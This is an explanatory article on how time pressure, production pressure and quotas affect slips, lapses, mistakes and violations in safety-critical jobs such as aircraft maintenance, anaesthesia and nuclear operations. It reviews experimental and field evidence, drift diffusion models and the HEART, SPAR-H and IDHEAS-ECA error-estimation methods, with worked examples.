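# How deadlines and production pressure affect errors and risk-taking in safety-critical work

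## Deadlines, quotas, errors and violations: the basic terms and the kinds of evidence

Aircraft mechanics, anaesthetists and rail traffic controllers can hurt someone if they make a mistake, and they often work under time pressure or with a target to meet. Psychologists, safety engineers, economists and accident investigators have studied how that pressure affects safety, using different methods and sometimes getting conflicting results. The same question arises at companies that build advanced AI systems, where staff test new models for dangerous abilities before release and may have a launch date to meet. The closest evidence from people is about programmers. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the better studies reported higher output and lower quality under time pressure.

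### Time limits, time pressure, production pressure and quotas

Suppose a maintenance crew has to replace a brake unit on an airliner. The job takes an hour by the manual, but the aircraft leaves in forty minutes.

The forty minutes are a time limit, which psychologists also call a time constraint. Time pressure is the feeling of needing to work faster because the available time seems too short. The mechanics feel it once they realise they are twenty minutes short. If the aircraft left in two hours, they would still have a time limit but no reason to hurry.

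How much pressure a shortage of time creates depends on the length of the job, so being twenty minutes short is worse on an hour's job than on a day's. In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015) told people how long a task would take and how long they would have, and asked how much time pressure they would feel. The relative difference between the two times, which scales the gap to the times involved, predicted the answers better than the ratio of the times or the simple difference between them.

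Researchers who want to create time pressure have to choose their limits carefully. For a study of doctors and nurses looking up answers to medical questions, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (*Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, 2019) planned limits of three, six and nine minutes. Clinicians in an earlier study had taken about six minutes on average, so the researchers expected the three-minute limit to put clinicians under time pressure on 84% of questions and the six-minute limit on only half.

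Feeling short of time can also impair decisions when the time available stays the same. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, DeDonno and Demaree (2008) had 163 students draw 100 cards from four decks, two of which made money over time and two of which lost it. They told every student to choose each card within two seconds, but told one group that this was usually enough time to learn the task and the other that it usually was not. On average, the first group drew 22 more good cards than bad ones, and the second group only 9 more. This result needs some caution because scores within each group varied by about twice the gap between the groups, and students who hear that most people run out of time may become discouraged as well as hurried. DeDonno and Demaree also varied the actual time allowed and found no significant effect, but they doubted that this part of the experiment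 had worked.

Suppose the duty manager at the airport mentions that the station has already had two late departures this week and that head office has noticed. This is production pressure, which is pressure from an organisation or a market to put output, schedule or cost ahead of other aims, including safety. Carayon (2007), in *Production Pressures*, uses a definition from a survey of anaesthetists that covers covert pressure and incentives as well as open orders. In a case she discusses, a hospital was one anaesthetist short and rarely cancelled operations. Because of this, staff persuaded an anaesthetist who was already overseeing three operations to cover another procedure, one that usually takes less than ten minutes. He took the wrong muscle relaxant from the refrigerator, which he had never done before, and afterwards blamed the rush. The patient came to no lasting harm. Carayon thinks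 that some of the pressure probably came from the anaesthetist himself.

Production pressure is harder to observe than a deadline. *Demands & Pressures*, guidance from Canada's energy regulator, the National Energy Board, lists some outward signs, such as leaders becoming less strict about procedures once work falls behind. Existing methods could not track production pressure in real time, so Hashemian (2024), in *Production Pressure in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, tried to estimate it hour by hour in Belgian rail traffic control by comparing output with safety results.

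A quota is a required amount of output per period with a reward or penalty attached. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* sets out the state's legal definition for warehouses. It covers a required speed, number of tasks or amount of material within a defined time, where a worker who falls short may be penalized, for instance through a bad review, a pay cut or dismissal. Two hundred packages an hour would qualify, and so would clearing everything that a conveyor belt delivers. The statute deals only with penalties, but a bonus can have the same effect. A quota does not always produce time pressure. If the brake crew must finish four jobs in a shift and can comfortably finish six, they don't have to rush.

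### Errors and violations

Suppose the aircraft leaves with a fault in the new brake unit. There are several ways in which the crew could have caused it, and they call for different remedies. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates errors, which people do not intend, from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure. It divides errors further:

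- A slip is an action that does not go as planned. The mechanic means to pick up one bolt and picks up its neighbour.
- A lapse is a failure of memory. The mechanic forgets to refit a locking pin.
- A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended. The mechanic tightens the bolts to the figure for a different model, believing it to be the right one.

If the mechanic knows that a second person must check the work and signs it off alone, that is a violation.

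Hurry can make slips, lapses, mistakes and violations more likely. It can contribute to a slip by drawing attention away from what the hands are doing. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, lists being in a hurry among the conditions in which an inspector looks at a defect and fails to see it. A lapse can follow when a hurried mechanic puts off a step, answers a question from the cockpit and returns to the wrong place in the sequence. Mistakes can increase because people gather less information before choosing a plan. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite a study of 34 Greek general practitioners who, when short of time, asked fewer questions about symptoms and examined patients less thoroughly. With a violation, somebody decides to skip a step, such as a second check that takes ten minutes the crew does not have, even though the mechanic's attention and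 memory may be working well.

HSE describes violations as rarely malicious and usually an attempt to get the job done. *Human factors*, from Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, gives a similar account. The toolkit sheet *Understanding human failure* sorts violations into routine ones, which have become the normal way of working; situational ones, which come from the conditions of the particular job; and exceptional ones, which happen when something has already gone badly wrong. Lack of time is a typical cause of situational violations, and if the schedule never improves, the shortcut may well become routine.

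Some evidence from aircraft maintenance links time pressure more closely to violations than to memory lapses. In *Associations between errors and contributing factors in aircraft maintenance*, Hobbs and Williamson (2003) used a questionnaire to collect 619 reports of safety occurrences and compared the type of error with the circumstances people described. Memory lapses were associated with fatigue, and rule violations with time pressure. However, these explanations came from the people who had the mishaps, and someone who skipped a check has a good reason to blame time pressure.

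The categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. HSE warns that one event may fit two of them, and that investigators often misclassify mistakes caused by poor training as violations. NOPSEMA counts a well-intentioned violation as a form of human error when it turns out badly, whereas HSE treats errors and violations separately. Reason accepts that failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation. Counts of "errors under time pressure" from two studies may therefore cover different things, and a reader has to check whether they include shortcuts.

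### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence about cause. The researcher decides by chance who has to hurry, so any later difference between the groups is unlikely to come from the sort of people in them. But the participants face no danger. Yates, Klatzky and Young, writing in the 1990s, discussed this limitation at length in *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, using an experiment in which students predicted a number from the heights of two bars. With six seconds per trial, the students began to rely more heavily on one bar than on the other, but they risked nothing worse than some embarrassment. Yates and colleagues considered it impossible to say whether findings from situations where people might lose a fifty-cent bonus also hold when they might choose the wrong treatment for their child. Most experiments also last only an hour or so and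 cannot show what months of pressure do. The range of participants is limited too. According to *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2017), researchers had shown little interest in managers, although managers make many of the decisions that put other people in a hurry.

Simulators bring the task closer to real work. A flight simulator reproduces how an aircraft responds to its controls without putting anyone at risk, and researchers can shorten the time available. But participants know that nobody will die. Yates and colleagues saw this as the main obstacle to simulating stress, because people would have to feel a threat that isn't there. It is probably less of an obstacle to simulating time pressure than fear, because a countdown works in much the same way in a simulator as on a flight deck.

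Surveys of workers pick up events that never enter an accident file. When the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) asked licensed aircraft engineers to describe safety occurrences, the most common errors were memory lapses and procedure shortcuts, and time pressure was among the factors they listed most often. The RAeS Human Factors Group (2011), part of the Royal Aeronautical Society, dates the survey to 1998 and notes that it did not examine how severe the outcomes were. Hobbs's study with Williamson very probably draws on the same survey, since Hobbs worked at the ATSB and the two samples are almost the same size, so the two should not count as independent support. A survey of this type also has no comparison group. If engineers are short of time on most days, they will mention time pressure in most reports, whether or not it caused the occurrences.

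Injury and incident records avoid some of the problems of memory, but they make it hard to separate the effect of pace from other changes during busy periods. Staff handle more jobs, so more can go wrong. They also work longer shifts and get tired, and managers fill gaps with newcomers. *Decision-making under pressure* (2018), a review of 95 papers on clinicians, treats time pressure as one of six connected influences, alongside workload, teamwork and the complexity of the case. Records are also incomplete, because workers do not report every injury.

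A hospital in Seattle shows how hard such records can be to interpret. Posner and Freund (2001), in *Patient Safety and Production Pressure*, describe an anaesthesia department whose caseload doubled in about ten years while the number of senior anaesthetists hardly changed. Each senior anaesthetist supervised more operating rooms at once, and the hours of anaesthesia delivered per senior anaesthetist per working day rose from 11 or 12 to 15 or 16. Reported close calls increased in the more productive months. Patient injuries per 1,000 anaesthetics fell. Posner and Freund suggest that the teams may have become better at rescuing patients, that close calls may not predict injuries as people assume, or that staff may have become more willing to report. The teams had also changed, as the share of cases with supervised nurse anaesthetists rose from 14% to 28%. The records of a single hospital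 cannot separate these explanations, and Posner and Freund warn against reading the fall in injuries as proof that the risk had not grown.

In a natural experiment, researchers try to avoid such problems by using an outside event or rule in place of random assignment. The California warehouse law could provide one. It took effect on 1 January 2022 and applies to employers with at least 100 workers at a single warehouse, or at least 1,000 across several. A researcher could compare injuries before and after that date at companies just above and just below the threshold, which ought to be similar in most other ways. The comparison would fail if companies stayed below 100 workers to avoid the law, or if something else changed for the larger companies in the same month.

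Accident investigations examine a single event in more depth than other kinds of evidence do, and they can trace a mechanic's error back to the people who drew up the schedule. In later work on maintenance, the ATSB describes many such errors as the visible result of problems deep in the organisation. But investigators know that the event ended in disaster, and this affects how they interpret what led to it. Reason observes that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that an enormous blunder caused a fatal outcome, when the cause was often a commonplace slip. Theories can also mislead investigators. After an Air Ontario airliner crashed at Dryden, Ontario, in 1989 with ice and snow on its wings, the psychologist Robert Helmreich concluded that time pressure and other stressors had quite likely affected the pilots' decisions. Yates and colleagues point out that he knew the research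 on stress and was looking for it, which may have helped him notice a real cause but may equally have led him to see one that was not there. Investigators also don't usually examine hurried departures that ended safely, so accident records alone cannot show how much hurry raises the risk.

### Errors per hour and errors per job

Studies of pressure also differ in how they count, and the choice of method can reverse a finding. A crew that does an hour's work in forty minutes works at one and a half times its ordinary pace. The invented figures below show 200 hours of work at the ordinary pace, followed by two possible results of hurrying.

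| | Hours | Jobs | Errors | Errors per 100 hours | Errors per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 200 | 200 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Hurried, small effect | 200 | 300 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Hurried, large effect | 200 | 300 | 24 | 12 | 8 |

In the second row the crew makes more errors per hour but fewer per job, so a researcher using timesheets would report that hurrying made the work less safe, and one using job cards would report the opposite. The two measures agree in the third row. The dividing line is 15 errors, at which the hourly rate has risen exactly as much as the pace, so each job is as safe as before.

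Which rate matters depends on who bears the risk. Passengers are exposed to mistakes in the work done on their aircraft, so errors per job concern them. A mechanic works a fixed shift and has more reason to care about injuries per hour. The total number of errors also depends on how many jobs are done. In the second row it rises from 10 to 12 because the crew does more jobs. If the airline had used the extra speed to finish the same 200 jobs sooner, the total would have fallen to 8. The Seattle figures for injured patients are rates per job. If a hospital's caseload doubles, that rate has to halve for the yearly number of injured patients to stay the same.

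## Why hurried people make more mistakes

A person usually makes more mistakes when doing the same task faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. In 1911 the psychologist Henmon showed people pairs of lines that differed slightly in length and had them press a button for the longer one. He found an orderly relation between how long a choice took and how likely it was to be right. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the research since then and notes that bumblebees and house-hunting ants show the same trade-off.

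### Deciding on less evidence

One of the mechanics on the brake job may have to decide whether a mark on the disc is a crack or a harmless scratch. Each look gives a little evidence, some of it misleading because the light is poor or the disc is dirty. The drift diffusion model, a leading account of such choices, represents this evidence as a running total that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the right answer at an average rate v, while random noise of size s moves it up and down. The mechanic decides when the total reaches a boundary at either a or −a, and makes an error if noise carries it to the wrong boundary first.

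Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give formulas for the chance of an error and the average time to decide:

- error = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))
- mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in its brackets grows. The formula for time follows from the one for errors. The total ends at +a after a correct decision and at −a after an error, so on average it ends at a × (1 − 2 × error). Dividing this by the total's average rate of movement, v, gives the time.

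Someone in a hurry brings the boundary closer. With v and s both set to 1, and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these results:

| Boundary a | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.99 |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 1.36 |
| 0.75 | 18.2% | 0.48 |
| 0.375 | 32.1% | 0.13 |

Lowering the boundary from 1.5 to 0.75 cuts decision time by about 65% and raises the error rate from about 5% to 18%. A very careful mechanic who lowers it from 3 to 1.5 saves 55% of the time and adds fewer than five errors per hundred decisions, but the error rate rises from about one in 400 to one in 21. In work where almost every decision has to be right, the second change is more alarming, even though it adds fewer errors.

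The formulas assume that the mechanic stops when satisfied. If a supervisor instead set a fixed time for each disc, the mechanic would have to decide by whether the total was above or below zero when time ran out. A limit of 1.36 units would raise the error rate from 5% to 12%, and a limit of 0.48 units would raise it from 18% to 25%. A fixed limit leads to more errors for the same average time because the mechanic can no longer finish early on marks that soon look clear and spend longer on the doubtful ones.

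Real people show this kind of trade-off. In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, people judging the direction of moving dots were right 98% of the time when the instructions stressed accuracy and 90% when they stressed speed. Under speed instructions, they cut less than a tenth of a second from each decision, about 16%, and made five times as many errors. Researchers can also estimate the boundary a person used from their answers and response times. The boundary fell under speed instructions by about half in *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* and by about a fifth in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*.

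Deciding on less evidence is unlikely to fully explain why hurried people make more mistakes. *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* reports that children told to be quick also spent less time on the parts of a response outside the decision, such as taking in the picture and pressing the button. An older rival theory holds that people either guess at once or decide with full care, and that hurry only makes them guess more often. Heitz describes a test by the psychologist Swensson, who had people judge which of two rectangles was longer. The results fitted the theory when the difference was easy to see, but when it was hard to see, accuracy still varied with response time after Swensson had removed the likely guesses. Heitz concludes that guessing alone cannot explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy. This matters to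 a supervisor because a mechanic who guesses probably knows it and could ask for a second look, while one who has settled for less evidence may consider the matter decided.

### Searching less, checking less

The model describes choices between two options, made in seconds. A doctor diagnosing a patient may need many minutes, has dozens of possible answers and decides what to look at next. The doctor therefore has more ways to save time.

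The simplest way to save time is to consider fewer possibilities. In *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*, ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede (2018) randomly assigned 75 residents (hospital doctors in specialist training) to diagnose written cases with or without time pressure. The hurried residents did worse, reported more stress and came up with fewer possible diagnoses. A doctor who never thinks of the right disease cannot test for it. Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on an early idea without weighing the alternatives. This narrowing is harder to find in real practice. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* followed residents through 55 real cases. In the 11 cases where they felt short of time, they looked at about eight pieces of information, much the same as in the others,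 although 11 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

People in a hurry also weigh information differently. In the older experiments that van der Vegt and colleagues summarise, people under time pressure compared options on fewer features and gave more weight to drawbacks. A simpler rule can still work well. In *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations*, Yang, Thompson and Bland (2014) had 97 student and experienced nurses judge whether simulated patients were at risk of sudden deterioration, using five signs that included breathing rate and heart rate. The nurses had 20 seconds for each of the first 12 patients and no limit for the other 13. With the limit, the weight they gave heart rate fell from 0.30 to 0.10 (all the weights and a constant add up to 1), while breathing rate stayed the main sign. Accuracy hardly changed. The nurses were right on 90% of easy cases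 with the limit and 88% without it, and on 39% and 41% of difficult cases.

Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that nurses can adapt to moderate time pressure, but the study's design limits how widely the finding applies. The numbers of judgements they report imply that 11 of the 12 timed patients were easy cases, so the result for difficult cases under time pressure rests on a single patient. The nurses also saw different patients with and without the time limit, which may explain part of the change in how they used heart rate. Yang and colleagues themselves point out that 20 seconds was enough to complete the task.

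Skipping a check saves more time than thinking faster, because it removes the whole step. For a doctoral thesis, Alqahtani interviewed 17 residents in Saudi Arabia about time pressure. One described a shortcut they took when they had no time to assess a patient's pain, which was to prescribe paracetamol even if the pain was serious. Another had taken over a patient with a blood clot and found that an overwhelmed colleague had forgotten to renew the anti-clotting drug for more than two days.

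Prescription records give some support to what the residents said. *Physicians under Pressure* reports that English general practitioners prescribed 6.4% more broad-spectrum antibiotics, which guidelines tell them to use sparingly, as the pressure on them increased. It also cites an American finding that doctors became more likely to prescribe opioids when appointments ran late, with an increase equal to 17% of the average rate. Writing a prescription can be quicker than explaining to a patient why they don't need one. *Labour intensity of guidelines may have a greater effect on adherence* (van den Berg, de Bakker and colleagues, 2009), based on a national survey of Dutch general practice, suggests that how much work a step takes may matter more than how busy the doctor is. If so, a manager who wants hurried staff to keep doing a check could start by making it shorter.

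Hurried people can also focus so narrowly on the main task that they miss other problems. A mechanic fitting a brake unit in forty minutes may do that job correctly but miss a worn hose beside it that an unhurried mechanic would have reported without being asked. One of Alqahtani's residents similarly described concentrating on one problem on the wards and missing something tiny that later turned out to be serious. Interviews like these can show how such misses happen, but they can't measure how often they happen.

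### Experiments in which accuracy fell

The broadest evidence is *A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance* (Szalma, Hancock and Quinn, 2008), which combined 827 results from 125 publications. Time pressure made people faster but less accurate on tasks of perception and thought. The average effect on overall performance was harmful but small, and results varied a great deal between studies. On tasks of physical movement, time pressure made people slower, and the data on accuracy were inconclusive. Few studies tested physical movement, so there is limited evidence about manual work such as surgery or mechanical repair.

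Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, some at their normal speed of about ten minutes each and others in half the time. They missed something major in 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Two of the radiologists made more mistakes than their colleagues at both speeds. The experiment was close to everyday work, since the radiologists used their own workstations and read the kind of scans they read every day, but with only five people, the size of the increase is uncertain.

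Hurry can also take away the benefit of a tool. For *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) gave clinicians three, six or nine minutes to look up each answer. The 109 participants, 85 of them final-year medical students, first answered 16 questions from their own knowledge and then again using a search system for medical literature.

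| Time pressure reported | Correct before searching | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| High | 31% | 41% |
| Medium | 35% | 55% |
| Low | 36% | 65% |

Searching improved accuracy by 29 percentage points when people felt they had plenty of time and by 10 when they felt rushed. Rushed participants also changed more right answers to wrong ones after searching. The table probably overstates the effect of time, because Van der Vegt and colleagues assigned the time limits at random but grouped the answers by whether people said afterwards that they had had enough time. People who fail to find an answer are more likely to say they had too little time, and hard questions cause both the failure and the complaint.

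Alqahtani's thesis avoids that problem by assigning the pressure at random. In one of its experiments, also published as *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2016), 42 residents diagnosed eight written cases on a computer. After each case, 23 of them saw a message about their progress, such as a warning that they were far behind schedule. The messages were false, and nobody had a time limit. The residents who saw them spent 96 seconds on a case, compared with 152 for the others, and scored 0.33 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.51.

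### Experiments that found no loss

Alqahtani had tried a milder version on 37 other residents, in which coloured bars on the screen suggested that they were behind, without any written warning. They hardly sped up, taking 97 seconds instead of 108 on straightforward cases and 191 instead of 205 on complex ones, and their accuracy was almost identical to that of the residents who saw no bars. The two experiments are consistent if accuracy depends on how long people actually spend on a case, rather than on whether they feel late.

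In *Time pressure in diagnosing written clinical cases*, Hooftman, Olson and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a short time limit from the effect of being told that time was short. They told American medical residents that they had enough time for some cases and too little for others, and independently set the real limit above or below the average time needed. The shorter limit lowered accuracy, though the statistical evidence was not strong (p = 0.044). Hearing that time was short made residents feel more pressed and less confident but had no detectable effect on accuracy. This seems to conflict with DeDonno and Demaree's card game, where people did worse after hearing that the time was usually too short. The results may differ because the card players had to learn from wins and losses as they played, whereas the residents drew on years of training, and worry may harm learning more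 than recall. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

Other results are harder to reconcile with a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In an experiment that Alqahtani describes, Norman and colleagues asked some residents to diagnose 20 cases as quickly as they could without making errors, and others to be slow and careful. The careful residents took longer but were no more accurate. Monteiro and colleagues obtained the same result in a follow-up that included emergency physicians as well as residents. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* reports that 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors took part. The doctors told to work quickly did spend less time in both experiments, so a failure to hurry cannot explain the result.

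The instructions may explain some of it. Norman's fast group could choose where to save time and could slow down for a case that worried them. The radiologists reading at double speed had much less freedom to do so. Written cases also differ from patients because all the information is already on the page. After a doctor has read it, more time allows more thought but brings no new test results. In the drift diffusion model, evidence keeps arriving for as long as the person waits, but in a written case it soon stops.

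Some of the null results are weak evidence in either direction. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, time pressure made emergency physicians quicker to list possible diagnoses. It had no significant effect on whether the list included the expected disease (P = .09), but a sample of about 40 could easily miss a real loss. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments that found no loss of accuracy when doctors were interrupted. These experiments don't test the effect of time pressure, because they compared interrupted doctors with uninterrupted ones, and in the experiment that added time pressure, both groups were under it.

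### Can some pressure improve performance?

A familiar claim is that people perform best under moderate pressure, because their attention wanders when they have too little and they become overwhelmed when they have too much. A graph of performance against pressure would then form an inverted U. This claim is often called the Yerkes-Dodson law, after a 1908 experiment on mice.

An inverted U can appear simply because of what people count. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) shows that the number of correct decisions per unit of time usually rises and then falls as the boundary moves outward. If the worked example includes a pause of one time unit between decisions, the mechanic makes 0.40 correct decisions per unit of time with the boundary at 1.5. Moving the boundary in to 0.4 raises this to 0.60, which is about the maximum, while pure guessing gives 0.50.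 A manager who looked only at correct inspections per hour would conclude that pressure had helped a great deal, even though 31% of the discs received a wrong verdict at that peak. In the model, errors per decision keep falling as the boundary moves outward.

According to Heitz, people rewarded for correct answers in experiments settle close to the boundary that earns them the most. If that carries over to paid work, workers may adjust quite accurately to a target, even one that gives too little weight to mistakes.

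The model leaves out boredom and alertness, so it does not rule out a benefit from mild pressure. If pressure made people concentrate, the rate v would rise, and they could become both faster and more accurate. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* offers a hint of this, with a higher estimated rate under speed instructions (0.08 against 0.05). Judging by the average values, the gain was too small to make up for the lower boundary. The experiment with children found no change in the rate. The nurses with 20 seconds per patient did about as well as they did without a limit, which suggests that mild pressure can be harmless but is not evidence that it helps.

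### When hurry costs accuracy and when it does not

How much hurrying increases errors depends largely on whether the lost time would have improved the decision. A mechanic who has already seen that a disc is cracked gains nothing from looking for another five minutes. Extra time can also make little difference on very hard problems. If the mechanic has never learned to tell this type of crack from a scratch, the drift rate v is close to zero. With v at 0.05, halving the boundary from 1.5 to 0.75 raises errors only from 46% to 48%, because the mechanic was close to guessing anyway. The residents in Alqahtani's milder experiment spent twice as long on complex cases as on straightforward ones but still scored only about 0.25, because more time could not supply knowledge they lacked.

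This may be why Alqahtani and colleagues found that pressure lowered accuracy only when the cases were not too difficult and the doctors had an intermediate level of expertise. They looked for this pattern after seeing the data, in a sample of 42, so it needs testing on new data. It is consistent with the model, in which hurry lowers accuracy by the most percentage points when a person can get the answer but needs time to reach it.

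Experts often need less time. Monteiro, Sherbino and Ilgen (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, found that experienced physicians were both quicker and more accurate than residents. Psychologists explain this partly by illness scripts, mental pictures of a disease that build up from seeing many similar patients and let a doctor recognise a case without working through it. In the model, practice is usually thought to raise v, although Zhang and Rowe (2014), in *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, note that newer studies challenge this explanation. If v doubles from 1 to 2, a person can halve the boundary from 1.5 to 0.75, keep the error rate at 4.7% and decide in a quarter of the time.

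Even experts who work accurately at their natural pace can make more mistakes when hurried. The radiologists who missed more at double speed were fully qualified. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) found that residents reached correct diagnoses faster than incorrect ones. Easy cases take less time and are more often diagnosed correctly, so this finding doesn't show what would happen if the same residents were asked to speed up.

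Recognition is also least reliable when an unusual problem looks like a common one. One case in Alqahtani's experiments was a man who had had ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, for 12 years and now had severe bloody diarrhoea. The diarrhoea had begun after six days on an antibiotic, and the correct diagnosis was pseudomembranous colitis, a bowel inflammation that antibiotics can cause. But a flare-up of ulcerative colitis was the obvious diagnosis, and a doctor who stopped at that familiar pattern would have no reason to feel unsure.

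Work that follows a procedure consists largely of carrying out steps in order, with only a little deciding. Peres, Mehta and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Performance*, point out that staff in high-risk industries often have to speed up such tasks to meet a deadline. *The Role of Time Pressure on Procedural Performance* (2025), a scoping review, treats time pressure as one of several performance shaping factors, the conditions engineers use to adjust their estimates of human error. An experienced mechanic can find the right bolt faster but can't shorten a pressure test that has to run for ten minutes. A crew that is ten minutes short must either delay the aircraft or leave out the test.

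## How safety engineers estimate error rates when time is short

Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear plant have to estimate how often people, as well as pumps and valves, will fail. Human reliability analysis is the part that covers people. Its main result is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one attempt.

Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 1,000 times, and the operators then have to start a backup by hand. If they fail at that once in 100 times, the plant loses cooling once in 100,000 times. If a lack of time makes them fail once in 10 times, it loses cooling once in 10,000 times. A tenfold error in the operators' failure rate therefore distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in the pump's.

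Plants seldom have records of how often operators fail at a particular task in a rare emergency, so most methods start from a general error rate for similar tasks and adjust it for performance shaping factors such as training, procedures and time. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra count about fifty such methods worldwide. HEART, SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA each treat time differently.

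### HEART: a multiplier of up to 11

J.C. Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985, and analysts have since used it in hospitals, railways, aviation and offshore engineering as well as nuclear plants. The analyst matches the task to one of nine general types, each with a nominal probability of failure, and decides which of 38 "error-producing conditions" apply. Each condition has a multiplier, which is the largest factor by which it could raise that probability. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) lists multipliers of about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure and 1.4 for boredom.

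A condition is seldom present at full strength, so the analyst also judges what proportion of the full effect applies. With M for a condition's multiplier and A for that proportion, the formula is:

- error probability = nominal probability × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

When A is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the condition changes nothing. When A is 1, the bracket equals the full multiplier.

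For the mechanics fitting a brake unit, HEART's nominal error probability is 0.003, the value for changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking. If the analyst judges that 40% of the full effect of time shortage applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error probability rises to 0.015, or about one in 67. If the crew is also slightly unfamiliar with this model of aircraft, at 10% of the full effect, a second multiplier of (17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2.6 raises the probability to 0.039, or about one in 26.

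The analyst's judgement of the proportion strongly affects the estimate. At 20% instead of 40%, time shortage alone would give 0.009, and at 80% it would give 0.027. Two careful analysts could easily disagree by that much about how rushed a crew is.

HEART's list describes the condition as a shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors, which helps explain why the multiplier is so high. A mechanic who picks up the wrong bolt will often find the mistake if there are ten minutes to look over the work, but not if the panel has to be closed at once.

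### SPAR-H: fixed levels for the time available

The Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, as a simpler method for the NRC's risk analysts. It divides work into diagnosis, with a base probability of 0.01, and action, with a base probability of 0.001. The analyst then chooses a level for each of eight performance shaping factors, and each level has a fixed multiplier. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, quote the levels of available time for diagnosis at a running plant:

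| Time available | Multiplier | Chance of a failed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to diagnose the problem at all | none | 1 |
| About two-thirds of the average time needed | 10 | 0.1 |
| Enough on average | 1 | 0.01 |
| One to two times the time needed, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| More than twice the time needed, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

An operator who needs half an hour on average to trace a fault but has only twenty minutes would therefore fail one time in ten. With a little over an hour, the same operator would fail one time in 10,000. SPAR-H uses the same multipliers for actions but defines the time levels differently.

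Several unfavourable factors together can push the result above 1, which is impossible for a probability. If an operator is short of time (10), under high stress (2) and working from an incomplete procedure (20), the multipliers come to 400, and 400 × 0.01 is 4. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H analysts use a correction, with N for the base probability and M for the combined multiplier:

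- error probability = N × M / [N × (M − 1) + 1]

The corrected probability is 4 / 4.99, or about 0.80. The correction multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. A base probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 400 makes them 400 to 99, or 400 failures in 499 attempts. The result stays below 1 however large the multiplier is.

### IDHEAS-ECA: running out of time and making a mistake

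A crew can fail because it makes a mistake, or because it does everything correctly but finishes too late. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which came out in 2022, estimates the two chances separately. Pt is the chance that the task takes longer than the time available when people work at a normal pace. Pc is the chance that they make a mistake that defeats the task even though there is enough time. The crew succeeds only if it avoids both, so the overall chance of failure is:

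- P = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

Suppose the time a task takes follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If 30 minutes are available, the limit is two standard deviations above the average, and about 2.3% of attempts overrun. If 25 minutes are available, the limit is only one standard deviation above the average, and about 16% overrun. Losing five minutes makes an overrun about seven times as likely, even though 25 minutes is still enough for most attempts.

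If the chance of a mistake is 1%, the overall chance of failure is about 3% when the crew has 30 minutes and 17% when it has 25. If the shorter limit also makes the crew hurry, tripling the chance of a mistake to 3%, the overall chance of failure rises only to 18%, because most failures still come from running out of time. A manager could then reduce the risk more by starting the task earlier than by telling people to concentrate.

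A bell curve can underestimate how often crews take a long time. The NRC notes that most crews finish at around the same time but a few take much longer, and it recommends a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side. The table compares the two distributions with the same average and standard deviation.

| Minutes available | Overruns, normal | Overruns, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
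| 25 | 16% | 15% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 3.8% |
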